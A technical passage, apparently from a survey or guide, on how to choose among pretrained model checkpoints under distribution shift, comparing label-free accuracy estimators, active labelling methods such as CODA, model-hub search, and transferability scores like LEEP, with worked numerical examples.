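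*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this over-confidence. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people in the training pictures are women. Networks trained on these pictures tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond.

More images make the estimate more precise but don't remove this error. If A and B fall on opposite sides of their thresholds for 250 of the 1,000 images, the five-point gap between the estimates is about three standard errors. The gap would be statistically significant, but choosing a checkpoint based on it would still give the wrong one.

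### Agreement on the line

Another approach builds on accuracy on the line, the tendency of ID and OOD accuracies to follow a straight line on the probit scale. Baek, Jiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the agreement between pairs of models often follows almost the same line. Agreement is the share of images to which two models give the same answer, so one can measure it without labels. The relationship is

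Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD) = slope × Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID) + offset

where Agr_ID is a pair's agreement on the original data and Agr_OOD its agreement on the new data. With many models, one can fit the slope and offset to all the pairs. The simpler version of the method then reads each model's accuracy off the line:

estimated acc_OOD = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + offset)

This version's estimate depends on the checkpoint only through its ID accuracy. A hospital can therefore use it to predict that accuracy will fall, but like any line fitted to ID accuracy, it can't distinguish between checkpoints with the same ID accuracy. When the slope is positive, it ranks the candidates in the same order as the accuracy rule does.

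The second version uses each pair's own agreement. Let v be a checkpoint's ID accuracy on the probit scale, and u its unknown OOD accuracy on the same scale. For each pair A and B,

(u_A + u_B) / 2 = Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD) + slope × [(v_A + v_B) / 2 − Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID)]

This comes from averaging the accuracy line for A and B and replacing the common offset with the one implied by the pair's agreement. Each pair gives one equation, and the method finds the values of u that best fit all the equations.

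For example, three checkpoints, A, B and C, are each 80% accurate on the original data, and each pair agrees on 85% of those images. The slope, fitted on a larger group of models, is 1. On the new data, A and B agree on 72% of the images, A and C on 75%, and B and C on 66%.

| Checkpoint | Reading off the line (offset −0.4) | Using each pair's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 74% |
| B | 67% | 55% |
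| C | 67% | 62% |

The second version separates the three models. The difference between the estimates for A and B depends only on how often each agrees with C. A agrees with C more often than B does, so A gets the higher estimate. The method needs at least three models, because two give only one equation for two unknowns. It also gives a higher estimate to whichever candidate agrees more with the rest. If A and C share a shortcut that fails on the new data, they will make the same mistakes, and B may be the best of the three.

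### How evenly the predictions spread

When a distribution shift lowers a network's accuracy, the network often assigns far too many images to a few classes. Average confidence doesn't show this, because it can be high even when the predictions are concentrated in those classes. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend a score that combines confidence with dispersity, their term for how widely the predictions are spread across classes.

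Put the class probabilities for n images and k classes into a matrix P, with one row per image. The nuclear norm of P is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend in each independent direction. The score divides it by its largest possible value:

score = ‖P‖_* / √(min(n, k) × n)

With four images and two classes, it works out as follows:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
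|---|---|---|
| Certain, two images in each class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four images in one class | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Undecided between the classes every time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The score can be computed without labels or source data, but it is higher when predictions are spread evenly across classes, even if the true classes are uneven. Suppose 90% of a clinic's scans are healthy. A checkpoint that classifies every scan correctly with full confidence scores 0.89, while one that wrongly calls half of the healthy scans diseased, also with full confidence, scores 1.00.

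Deng and colleagues tested the effect of uneven class sizes by removing images from corrupted ImageNet data. For a single vision transformer, the nuclear norm still predicted accuracy well as long as the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common class. Below that ratio, the nuclear norm became less reliable, while average confidence was hardly affected.

MaNo, a related score, rescales each image's class scores to add up to 1, averages their fourth powers and takes the fourth root. It rises as predictions become more confident but doesn't depend on which classes they fall in, so Deng and colleagues classify it as a measure of confidence, not of spread across classes.

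### One model across many shifts, or many models on one

Researchers use these methods for two tasks. One is to estimate a fixed model's accuracy on several new datasets, for instance to decide which hospitals can safely use it. The other is to rank several models on one new dataset, which is what a person choosing a checkpoint needs.

A method can rank checkpoints correctly without estimating their accuracies well, and vice versa. If two checkpoints have true accuracies of 55% and 50%, estimates of 64% and 59% are each 9 points too high but rank them correctly. If the true accuracies are 60.5% and 59.5%, estimates of 59.5% and 60.5% are each off by only 1 point but lead to choosing the wrong checkpoint.

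Tracking one model's accuracy across datasets is usually easier than ranking different models on one dataset. As a corruption gets stronger, a fixed network's accuracy and confidence tend to fall together. Across four groups of shifted datasets, Deng and colleagues found an average R² of 0.984 between the nuclear norm and a fixed model's accuracy, and 0.891 for ATC. When they ranked different models on one dataset at a time, the average rank correlations were 0.883 for the nuclear norm and 0.760 for ATC. *ODP-Bench* likewise notes that many published results above 0.95 come from models that share one architecture.

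*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) ranks datasets by how well a given model will do on them, so it doesn't address the choice between models, although its title could suggest that it does.

### What ODP-Bench found

*ODP-Bench* tests how well ten methods rank many models on one shift at a time. It covers 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. The shifts include artificial corruptions, drawings, new hospitals, new wildlife cameras, product reviews by different customers, and subgroups of people for whom a misleading cue fails. For the shifted versions of ImageNet, the candidates are 109 sets of weights from torchvision. Yu, Li and colleagues trained the models for the other datasets themselves.

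Their main measure is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and they call a method effective on a dataset when this correlation exceeds 0.7. The counts and averages below are calculated from their published correlations.

| Method | What it measures | Average correlation | Datasets above 0.7 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Share of predictions above the threshold | 0.68 | 19 of 29 | −0.10, video frames |
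| Agreement | Agreement on the line | 0.67 | 20 of 29 | −0.64, Camelyon17 |
| COTT | Like COT, with a threshold | 0.59 | 18 of 29 | −0.88, Waterbirds |
| Neighbourhood invariance | Whether predictions survive small changes to the image | 0.51 | 15 of 27 | −0.79, CheXpert |
| Dispersion score | How far apart the predicted classes lie in feature space | 0.47 | 7 of 29 | −0.85, online comments |
| Nuclear norm | Confidence and spread | 0.46 | 7 of 29 | −0.78, online comments |
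| COT | Distance between the predicted classes and the original mix | 0.36 | 7 of 29 | −0.96, Waterbirds |
| MaNo | Confidence | 0.34 | 4 of 29 | −0.47, CheXpert |
| Difference of confidences | Change in average confidence | 0.26 | 5 of 29 | −0.75, CheXpert |
| Meta-distribution energy | Energy, computed from the class scores | −0.34 | 0 of 29 | −0.89, cell images |

Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the type of test researchers most often use to evaluate such methods. Natural shifts were harder, and no method reached 0.7 on either of the two wildlife-camera datasets.

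The results were worst on three datasets that test the subgroup for which a misleading cue fails: blond men in CelebA, waterbirds photographed on land in Waterbirds, and women who are ill in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. COT and COTT assume that the mix of classes has hardly changed, but each of these subgroups contains only one class, so they give a poor rating to a model that correctly puts every image in that class. On CheXpert, the correlation was only 0.05 for ATC and −0.53 for agreement, so a hospital that worries about such a cue shouldn't rely on either method.

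Single-class test data don't always cause this failure. Yu, Li and colleagues tested one class at a time from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and ATC's correlation stayed between 0.74 and 0.88. They conclude that the misleading cue plays a key part in the failure.

### How much these methods add to ID accuracy

Neither Deng and colleagues nor *ODP-Bench* include ranking by ID accuracy in their comparisons, so, as with *TopoGeoScore*, a method with a high correlation may rank checkpoints no better than ID accuracy does. For example, ATC's correlation on ImageNet-V2 is 0.99, but ID accuracy does about as well there. The agreement method would give exactly the same ranking as ID accuracy if the benchmark used the version that estimates accuracy from the line.

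Deng and colleagues compute the difference of confidences by adding the change in confidence to the checkpoint's ID accuracy, while *ODP-Bench* describes the method as the change alone. On ImageNet-Sketch, the first form has a correlation of 0.96 and the second 0.48. The two pools of models differ, but ID accuracy may well account for much of the first form's higher correlation.

A better test uses shifts where ID accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on the shifted data. The table compares ATC and the nuclear norm on some of the datasets that both papers use.

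| Shifted data | ATC, Deng and colleagues | Nuclear norm, Deng and colleagues | ATC, *ODP-Bench* | Nuclear norm, *ODP-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.994 | 0.939 | 0.993 | 0.260 |
| ObjectNet | 0.962 | 0.952 | 0.794 | 0.674 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.742 | 0.325 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.503 | 0.135 |
| iWildCam | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.669 | 0.103 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.111 | 0.772 | 0.296 | 0.632 |

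Miller and colleagues found that ID accuracy was almost useless as a guide on Camelyon17, the tumour data from a new hospital. In both papers, ATC does badly there and the nuclear norm does fairly well. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with strong Gaussian noise, another shift where ID accuracy is a poor guide, with 0.220 for ATC and 0.939 for the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm probably does better because networks that fail on such data put most images into a few classes, which it detects. These results are the best evidence that unlabelled data can provide information that ID accuracy doesn't.

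But the nuclear norm's results on the ImageNet datasets depend heavily on the candidates. Deng and colleagues used 180 models from timm and 90 trained on captioned images. With torchvision's weights, the correlation on ImageNet-V2 falls from 0.939 to 0.260. The training recipes may be part of the reason, because many of torchvision's newer weights were trained with label smoothing, which teaches a network to be less confident. If the classes are balanced and the smoothing strength is 0.1, a checkpoint that classifies every image correctly and matches its training targets exactly scores about 0.90 instead of 1.00. The newer weights could therefore be more accurate and still score lower. ATC avoids this problem because it sets each checkpoint's threshold from that checkpoint's own predictions on the source data.

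Training recipes can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10.1, the nuclear norm's correlation is 0.879 in Deng and colleagues' study but 0.526 in *ODP-Bench*, which trained all its CIFAR-10 networks with one code library's default settings.

Someone comparing two checkpoints with equal accuracy can also compute the nuclear norm on the original data, to at least check for an effect of the training recipe. If the scores differ there, a similar difference on the new data is not evidence that one checkpoint is more robust.

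Neither paper tests candidates with matched ID accuracies. The torchvision pool ranges from AlexNet to large vision transformers, and their ImageNet accuracies span about 30 points. A method can rank such a pool well and still fail to order the models at the top. In one experiment with NICO++, which shifts image backgrounds, ATC had a correlation of 0.95 across all the models. Of the ten models it ranked highest, eight were among the best ten, but the correlation within those ten was only 0.46. On ImageNet-A, MaNo ranked the whole pool poorly but had a correlation of 0.93 among the models it placed in the top tenth. Choosing between close candidates is more like ordering the top ten than ranking the whole pool, and these two examples are too few to show which method does it best.

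### Selection from five unlabelled images

Five images are far too few to estimate an accuracy. Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Coherence*, nevertheless use five unlabelled images to choose among snapshots of one training run. Their method looks for the point in training at which the network starts to treat the new images differently from the original ones:

1. Put the run's snapshots in order, numbered from 0 to τ. Run the source validation pictures and the five new images through each of them.
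2. For every layer, compute four averages of its outputs, called activations: the mean activation, the mean of the features' squared averages, the mean squared activation, and the mean product of two different features.
3. Each average now traces one curve over training for the source pictures and another for the new images. For each snapshot t, compute how strongly the two curves correlate before and after it: (t/τ) × correlation from 0 to t − ((τ − t)/τ) × correlation from t to τ.
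4. For each layer, take the snapshot with the highest value for any of the four averages.
5. Average the layers' choices, giving more weight to layers in which the curves move in opposite directions more strongly after the split.

Suppose the snapshots are numbered 0 to 10, and a layer's source curve rises steadily. The curve for the new images rises at the same rate up to snapshot 6 and then falls. At snapshot 6, the value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × (−1), or 1.0. It is 0.95 at snapshot 5 and 0.89 at snapshot 8, so the method selects snapshot 6 for this layer. The method assumes that the network's accuracy on the new data peaks at about the same point.

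The main experiments use ConvNeXt-Large, a network with about 200 million weights, trained on ImageNet. The first four datasets in the table use ImageNet's classes. For the last four, which have new classes, Guiroy and colleagues trained a linear probe on the selected snapshot. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| New data | Snapshot with the best ID accuracy | Neural Coherence, five images | Best snapshot |
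|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.75 | 36.34 | 37.72 |
| ImageNet-R | 34.08 | 34.32 | 35.32 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.58 | 14.45 | 14.58 |
| ObjectNet | 36.55 | 36.51 | 36.55 |
| Food | 41.72 | 43.80 | 44.45 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 19.46 | 21.13 | 21.40 |
| Plants (PlantNet-300K) | 35.08 | 35.08 | 35.08 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 74.87 | 74.53 | 74.87 |

With the original classes, the method gains 0.59 and 0.24 points on two datasets and loses 0.13 and 0.04 on the other two. It gains more with new classes, 2.08 points on food and 1.67 on iNaturalist. The method loses little where the accuracy rule already finds the best snapshot, which matters because users can't know in advance whether the rule has found it. In earlier experiments with small networks that learn new classes from one example each, the method closed on average 48% of the gap between the accuracy rule and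 the best snapshot.

Guiroy and colleagues repeated the same-label selections with 250 different sets of five images, and the results varied very little, so the choice of images hardly matters. The repeats don't test whether the gains would recur in another training run, and the ConvNeXt snapshots seem to come from only one.

The method is of little use to most people choosing from a hub, because it needs an ordered series of snapshots and the source validation data. ResNet-50's A1 and A1H checkpoints, for example, come from separate training runs, so they don't form such a series. For checkpoint selection, the method also assumes that the best snapshot for the new data comes no later than the best one for the original data, so it can't help when training stopped too early for the new data.

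Guiroy and colleagues also adapted the method to choosing between pretraining datasets. In this version, the series consists of models trained on different mixtures of two datasets, and a hub user would have to train these models. When it used five images to choose among four datasets, the method found the best one in 42% to 99% of trials, depending on the target. It did worst on traffic signs, where its choices averaged 41.4% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for the best dataset.

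## Testing candidates on a limited number of labelled examples

Labels show which of two disagreeing checkpoints is right, which unlabelled images can't do. With a random labelled sample from deployment, choosing a checkpoint requires no assumption about the distribution shift, and the main problem is how many labels are needed.

Labels matter most when the mix of classes may have changed. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares networks that extract features from images of blood cells. A label-free score for how evenly the predictions spread over the classes picked the best network when every cell type was equally common, but failed consistently when the mix was skewed. The paper identifies no way to choose a network without labels that has been shown to be robust to such changes.

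### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose checkpoints A and B classify the same n labelled examples. As in McNemar's test, only the examples on which exactly one checkpoint is right affect the comparison. If d is their share and δ is the true difference in accuracy, the standard error is the earlier one, √(d / n), with a small correction for the size of the gap:

SE of the difference = √((d − δ²) / n)

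For a result that is significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To get such a result 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 (d − δ²) / δ²

| Examples on which exactly one is right | Labels to detect 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
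| 10% | 7,800 | 860 | 310 |
| 15% | 11,800 | 1,300 | 460 |
| 25% | 19,600 | 2,200 | 780 |

Testing both checkpoints on the same examples saves a lot of labelling. With separate samples and accuracies around 70%, detecting a three-point difference would take about 3,700 labels per checkpoint.

The disagreement rate on unlabelled images is an upper limit on d, so the chooser can plan the sample before labelling any images. Only the images on which A and B disagree need labels. If they disagree on 20% of the images, a comparison that calls for 1,300 random images needs only about 260 labels. Those labels show which checkpoint is better but not how accurate either one is, because they leave out the images on which the two agree.

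Choosing the better checkpoint also takes fewer labels than proving that it is better. Suppose checkpoint A is three percentage points more accurate than checkpoint B, exactly one of them is right on 15% of images, and the chooser labels 100 images at random. The difference will rarely be statistically significant, but A will come out ahead about 78% of the time, counting a tie as half. Picking the checkpoint with the higher score then loses 0.7 points of accuracy on average, compared with 1.5 for a coin toss.

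These calculations assume independent examples. Ten scans from each of 50 patients contain less information than one scan from each of 500 patients. They also assume a sample size fixed in advance. Testing after each of ten equal batches and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

Rare cases need to be sampled separately. If unmarked cancers make up 2% of a clinic's photographs, a random sample of 500 labelled photographs will include about ten of them, too few to compare two checkpoints. Even if a checkpoint classified 100 such cases without a mistake, its true error rate on them could be as high as 3%.

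### Why the best of many candidates scores too high

If 20 checkpoints are all 70% accurate on the deployment data and each is tested on its own 500 examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.05 points. The highest of 20 independent normal values is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint will score about 74%. Someone who requires 72% accuracy would accept it, although none of the 20 meets that requirement.

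A shared test set reduces this bias because an unusually easy sample raises all the scores together and doesn't favour one candidate. If exactly one of any two checkpoints is right on 15% of the examples, the winner's average excess falls from 3.8 points to

1.87 × √(0.15 / (2 × 500)) = 2.3 points

The candidate with the highest score is still the best guess from the data, but that score tends to overestimate its accuracy. Testing the winner on a fresh random sample removes this bias, though with 500 new labels the estimate still has a margin of error of about four points either way. Anyone with a fixed labelling budget should set some labels aside for this test before comparing the candidates.

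### Choosing which examples to label

The useful images for comparing two candidates are those on which they disagree. With 20 candidates, almost every image may produce some disagreement, but some images are more useful to label than others. Active model selection methods choose which examples to label one at a time, using the candidates' predictions and the labels collected so far.

*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) proposes Model Selector, which needs only the predicted class from each candidate. The method first gives every candidate the same probability of being the best and assumes that the best one errs with probability ε. After each label, it multiplies a candidate's probability by 1 − ε if the candidate was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It then selects the next example to label, choosing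 the one expected to leave the least uncertainty about which candidate is best.

Suppose there are four candidates and ε is 0.4. For one image of an animal, two candidates predict "fox" and two predict "dog". If the label is "fox", the first two rise from 25% to 30% each, and the others fall to 20% each. If all four had predicted "fox", no label could have changed the probabilities, so the method wouldn't have selected that image for labelling. To set ε without labels, Okanovic and colleagues treat the candidates' most common prediction as the true label and choose the value that works best under that assumption. When there are many classes, they instead draw the stand-in label at random from the predictions.

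Tests of the method covered 18 collections with more than 1,500 models in total. In the most favourable case, it needed 94% fewer labels than the best rival method to find the single best model every time. To get within one point of the best model, it needed fewer labels on 14 collections, the same number on one and more on three. The median saving was about 43%.

The largest increase, 24%, came on Drift, a dataset that differs markedly from the candidates' training data. There the procedure set ε to 0.5, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so the method was in effect sampling at random. Okanovic and colleagues regard this as the correct response to a strong shift. It also means that the method can fail to reduce the number of labels needed when someone most needs labels.

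CODA is a later method from Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*. It also uses information about which classes each candidate confuses:

1. Run every candidate on the unlabelled images and add up their class probabilities. The class with the highest total is the image's consensus label.
2. Compare each candidate with the consensus to get a first estimate of its confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each class when a given class is the true one.
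3. Compute each candidate's probability of being the best. If f_k(x) is the probability density that candidate k has accuracy x, and F_l(x) is the probability that candidate l has an accuracy below x, this is the integral of f_k(x) × Π F_l(x) over all x, where the product runs over the other candidates.
4. For each image, work out how much each possible label would reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best, and average over the labels according to how likely they are.
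5. Ask an expert to label the image with the largest expected reduction, update every candidate's confusion matrix, and return to step 3.

Across 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one point of the best more than half the time with fewer than 25 labels, and more than 80% of the time with fewer than 100. Kay and colleagues report that it needed over 70% fewer labels than the previous best method, though this is again a maximum. On 18 of the tasks, CODA's choices over the first 100 labels were closer on average to the best model than those of five other methods.

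Fifteen of the tasks include a distribution shift and a comparison with choosing by in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The table gives the gap to the oracle in points. The last row is an average calculated from the published results.

| Shifted data | Highest ID accuracy | 100 random labels | CODA before any labels | CODA, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 9.8 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
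| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | 4.3 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Twelve shifts between photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

A hundred randomly chosen labelled examples work well here, even though they can't reliably detect a difference much smaller than ten points between two checkpoints. They are enough to rule out the poor candidates, and a wrong choice among the rest loses little accuracy. On Camelyon17, where ID accuracy is almost useless for choosing a checkpoint, selecting with these labels loses half a point compared with the best candidate. Selecting by the candidates' consensus, without labels, would have lost 11.3 points because the consensus was badly wrong on that dataset.

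On the satellite images, though, ID accuracy was the better guide. When ID and OOD accuracy have a close linear relationship, a large ID test can rank the candidates more precisely than a small OOD sample. ID accuracy also beat 100 randomly chosen labelled examples on two of the twelve shifts between kinds of picture. It is therefore sensible to combine a small labelled sample with ID accuracy, and to override a clear ID lead only when the sample clearly contradicts it.

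These candidates were snapshots from several training methods, saved every epoch or two, so some were probably much worse than others. Checkpoints with the same ID accuracy may be harder to tell apart, and Kay and colleagues don't test such a group separately.

CODA did worse than random sampling on four of the 26 tasks, including Camelyon17. The worst failure was on CoLA, a set of sentences to classify as grammatical or not. After 50 labels, CODA's choice was 0.4 points below the best model, but after 100 it was 56 points below. CODA had switched to a model that always gave the same answer, because it had overestimated how balanced the classes were. Checking the chosen model on a separate random sample would have exposed this.

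That sample is necessary anyway, because active methods select examples on which the candidates disagree. These tend to be hard, so a candidate's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy in use.

Similar methods now exist for language models. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) proposes Select-LLM, which chooses the questions whose annotations should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best for the whole set.

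### Choosing which models to keep testing

Running ten image classifiers on a few thousand pictures takes little compute, so most of the effort goes into labelling the pictures. With hundreds of language models, compute becomes a significant burden too, and it is better to drop the weak ones early.

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, evaluated 2,026 Hugging Face models derived from four base models: Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion weights, Mistral-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing only models derived from the same base keeps the compute needed to run them the same, so the task is close to choosing among checkpoints of one architecture.

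Within each family, a hidden gem is a model that is in the top 1% by performance, is not among the most-downloaded 1%, and outperforms every model that is. Kahana and colleagues tested the models on 2,500 questions, divided equally among five benchmarks covering science, common sense, general knowledge, coding and school mathematics. They found gems in every family on every benchmark.

| Family | Best popular model, overall | Best gem, overall | Best popular model, mathematics | Best gem, mathematics |
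|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 71.6 | 73.2 | 83.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 78.3 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 69.6 | 40.6 | 80.7 |
| Llama 8B | 71.3 | 74.7 | 83.2 | 96.0 |

Some of the smaller gains could be luck, because each gem was chosen as the best of hundreds of models on the same questions that measure its gain. Suppose 50 models in a family were as good as the popular one and, for any two of them, only one was right on 15% of the questions. The highest scorer would still appear better by about 1.2 points overall and 2.8 points on a single benchmark. Six of the 20 gains on single benchmarks and the overall gain for Qwen 7B are smaller than these figures. Luck can't explain Mistral's large gains or Llama's 12.8-point gain in mathematics.

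Someone reading model cards would have found few of these models. Of the 24 gems, 19 had no performance results in their documentation, and three had results only for unrelated tasks. The other two include the most striking example, the Llama model that scores 96.0% in mathematics. It was one of the easiest to find because it is an official Nvidia release with a reported score on the same benchmark.

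Kahana and colleagues adapted an algorithm called sequential halving to avoid running every model on every question. The standard version tests every model on a few questions, drops the worse half, tests the rest on more questions, and repeats until one model is left. In their version, all the models in a round get the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. The first round also cuts the field to 100 models, because most uploaded models are far worse than the best. With an average of 50 questions per model, each model gets 30 in the first round, while those in the last round get 600.

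Over 100 repetitions at this budget, the search returned a model with an average rank between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the family. Standard sequential halving returned models with average ranks between 7.7 and 41. The models selected by the search were on average about 4.5 points more accurate overall than the best popular ones, but most of this gain came from the Mistral family. In the other three families, the gain was between 0.7 and 2.3 points. Even with ten questions per model, the search beat the popular models on average in every family.

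The search saves computation more than labels. The final models still answer hundreds of questions, all of which need known answers, whereas CODA runs every candidate on all the data but reduces the number of labels needed. The study measures only benchmark performance, not robustness to shift, so it can't show whether a gem keeps its lead on questions unlike those in the benchmarks. Someone with a labelled deployment sample could run the same algorithm on that sample instead.

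### When no candidate is good enough

Even the best available checkpoint may not be good enough, so the chooser should set a minimum accuracy, both on average and for the worst subgroup, before looking at any results. If the task requires 90% and the winner gets 84% on 200 fresh examples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%, and the chooser should reject all the candidates.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied one such shift, called provenance shift, in which the relation between a text's source and its label changes after training. Text classifiers often learn from several sources, such as different hospitals, and one source may have many more positive cases than another. A model can then use signs of the source, such as a local abbreviation, as a shortcut to the label. Tan and colleagues trained models on data in which positive cases were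 about four times as common in one source as in the other, then tested them with the ratio reversed.

With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst subgroup of the reversed data was 83% for detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, 51% for detecting hate speech and 37% for predicting a patient's death. Guessing would score 50%. Tan and colleagues then checked every stage of training, as if someone could pick the snapshot that did best on the reversed data. Accuracy never came close to its level on data like the training set.

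Discarding training examples until the label was equally common in both sources helped more, raising the average across the three tasks from 57% to 65%. But it failed for the mortality models, which were still at 47%.

The candidates in this experiment were snapshots from one training method, and the shift was simulated. Checkpoints on a model hub may differ more in their pretraining, and one of them might rely less on the shortcut. But if they all learned the same shortcut, testing them on more labelled examples will only confirm that they all fail.

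A labelled sample can also show how much change in the data a checkpoint will tolerate. Tan and colleagues resampled their test data to vary the relation between source and label, and found that accuracy on the worst subgroup fell almost linearly as that relation moved further from the one in training (R² of 0.86 to 0.97). A hospital that records the source of its notes could use this trend to estimate when a model's accuracy will fall below the minimum.

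### When the labels can't separate the candidates

If two checkpoints tie on 500 labelled examples from deployment, a large difference in their accuracy there is unlikely. When one is right and the other wrong on 15% of the examples, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points either way. Someone who could accept a loss of that size can stop labelling and choose between them on other grounds.

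Running cost is the easiest of these to compare, and the difference lasts as long as the system is in use. Documentation also matters, because someone will eventually have to reproduce the preprocessing, check the licence or find out why the model fails on a new kind of image. If two checkpoints are tied, the one with a clear training record and a fixed version is the safer choice.

The other option is to keep both and combine them in an ensemble, usually by averaging their class probabilities. This requires running every member on each input, and it helps only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose three checkpoints each classify 70% of images correctly in a two-class task, and the ensemble takes the majority vote. It would be right 78% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70% if they always erred together.

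An ensemble can also be worse than its members. If exactly one of any two of these checkpoints is right on 15% of images, the majority's accuracy can lie anywhere between 62.5% and 77.5%. It is lowest when, on every image that only some of them get right, two are wrong and outvote the third. In Kay and colleagues' results for Camelyon17, the candidate that agreed best with an ensemble of all 40 was 13.1 points less accurate than the best candidate, so the ensemble's own predictions were probably poor. The chooser should therefore treat an ensemble as one more candidate and score it on the same labelled examples, which requires no new labels if the class scores for each example have been saved.

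## Choosing a checkpoint that will be adapted to a new task

A clinic with labelled examples can also use them to fit a new output layer or fine-tune the whole network. The accuracy that matters is then the accuracy after this training. Two checkpoints that are equally accurate as downloaded may differ after adaptation, both on the new task and on data from another hospital.

### Do better ImageNet models transfer better?

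Early evidence supported the accuracy rule. Kornblith and others found that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better after transfer to 12 other datasets of subjects such as food, birds and cars. But Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* that the images in all 12 datasets, like ImageNet's, came from the web, often through keyword searches.

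Fang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 19 architectures, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They tuned the training settings for each architecture. The table shows how much the score on the new task rose for every 10 points of ImageNet accuracy, according to a line fitted to the models above 70%. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| New task | Measure | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
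|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | Macro F1 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera traps | Accuracy | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | AUC | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | Accuracy | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | Agreement with doctors' grades (kappa) | 0.1 |
| Satellite images | Accuracy | 0.0 |

The trends look much stronger with the weaker models included, so ImageNet accuracy can rule out a very old network, but on most of these tasks it is little help in choosing among modern ones.

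A flat line could also mean that a task has no room for improvement. That may be true of the satellite images, where accuracies were around 98% or more, but the eye disease task did have room. The winning entry in a public competition on those data scored 0.936 on a kappa scale from 0 to 1. Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 0.896 with extra data, larger images and stronger augmentation, while ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, reached 0.890. Stronger colour and geometric augmentation alone raised the score by about 0.03.

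The study compares architectures, so it doesn't show how well ImageNet accuracy ranks different weights for the same architecture. With frozen features, it can rank them in reverse order, as it did for most of PyTorch's pairs. Renggli and colleagues are more optimistic about full fine-tuning. They think ranking models pretrained on the same dataset by reported accuracy takes little compute and is often near-optimal. Neither finding justifies choosing a checkpoint because its accuracy is 0.3 points higher.

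### LEEP and LogME

Transferability scores predict how well a checkpoint will perform after adaptation without running the full training. Most need labelled examples of the new task but not the checkpoint's original training data.

LEEP, short for log expected empirical prediction, is one of the simplest. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, use the old classes as clues to the new ones:

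1. Run the labelled examples through the checkpoint with its original output layer, and record the probability θ(x_i)_z that it gives to each original class z for each example x_i.
2. For each original class z, compute how often each new label y goes with it, counting every example in proportion to its probability for z. This gives P(y | z).
3. Combine the two to predict each example's new label, and average the logarithm of the probability of the correct label y_i.

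As a formula,

LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log( Σ_z P(y_i | z) θ(x_i)_z )

The score is at most zero, and higher is better. Suppose a textile mill has two pictures of undamaged cloth and two of torn cloth, and the checkpoints' only original classes are velvet and spider web.

| Picture | A: probability of velvet | A: probability of the right new label | B: probability of velvet | B: probability of the right new label |
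|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Sound | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Torn | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Torn | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| LEEP | | −0.39 | | −0.65 |

For checkpoint A, the velvet probabilities add up to 2.0, and the sound pictures contribute 1.6 of that, so P(sound | velvet) is 0.8. In the same way, P(sound | spider web) is 0.2. The probability of the right label for the first picture is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74.

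A has the higher score, but B separates the two kinds of cloth just as cleanly. B gives every picture of undamaged cloth a velvet probability above 0.5 and every picture of torn cloth one below 0.5, so a new output layer could classify them perfectly. B scores lower only because it is less confident, so the LEEP score, like the nuclear norm, could be lower for a checkpoint merely because its developer used label smoothing.

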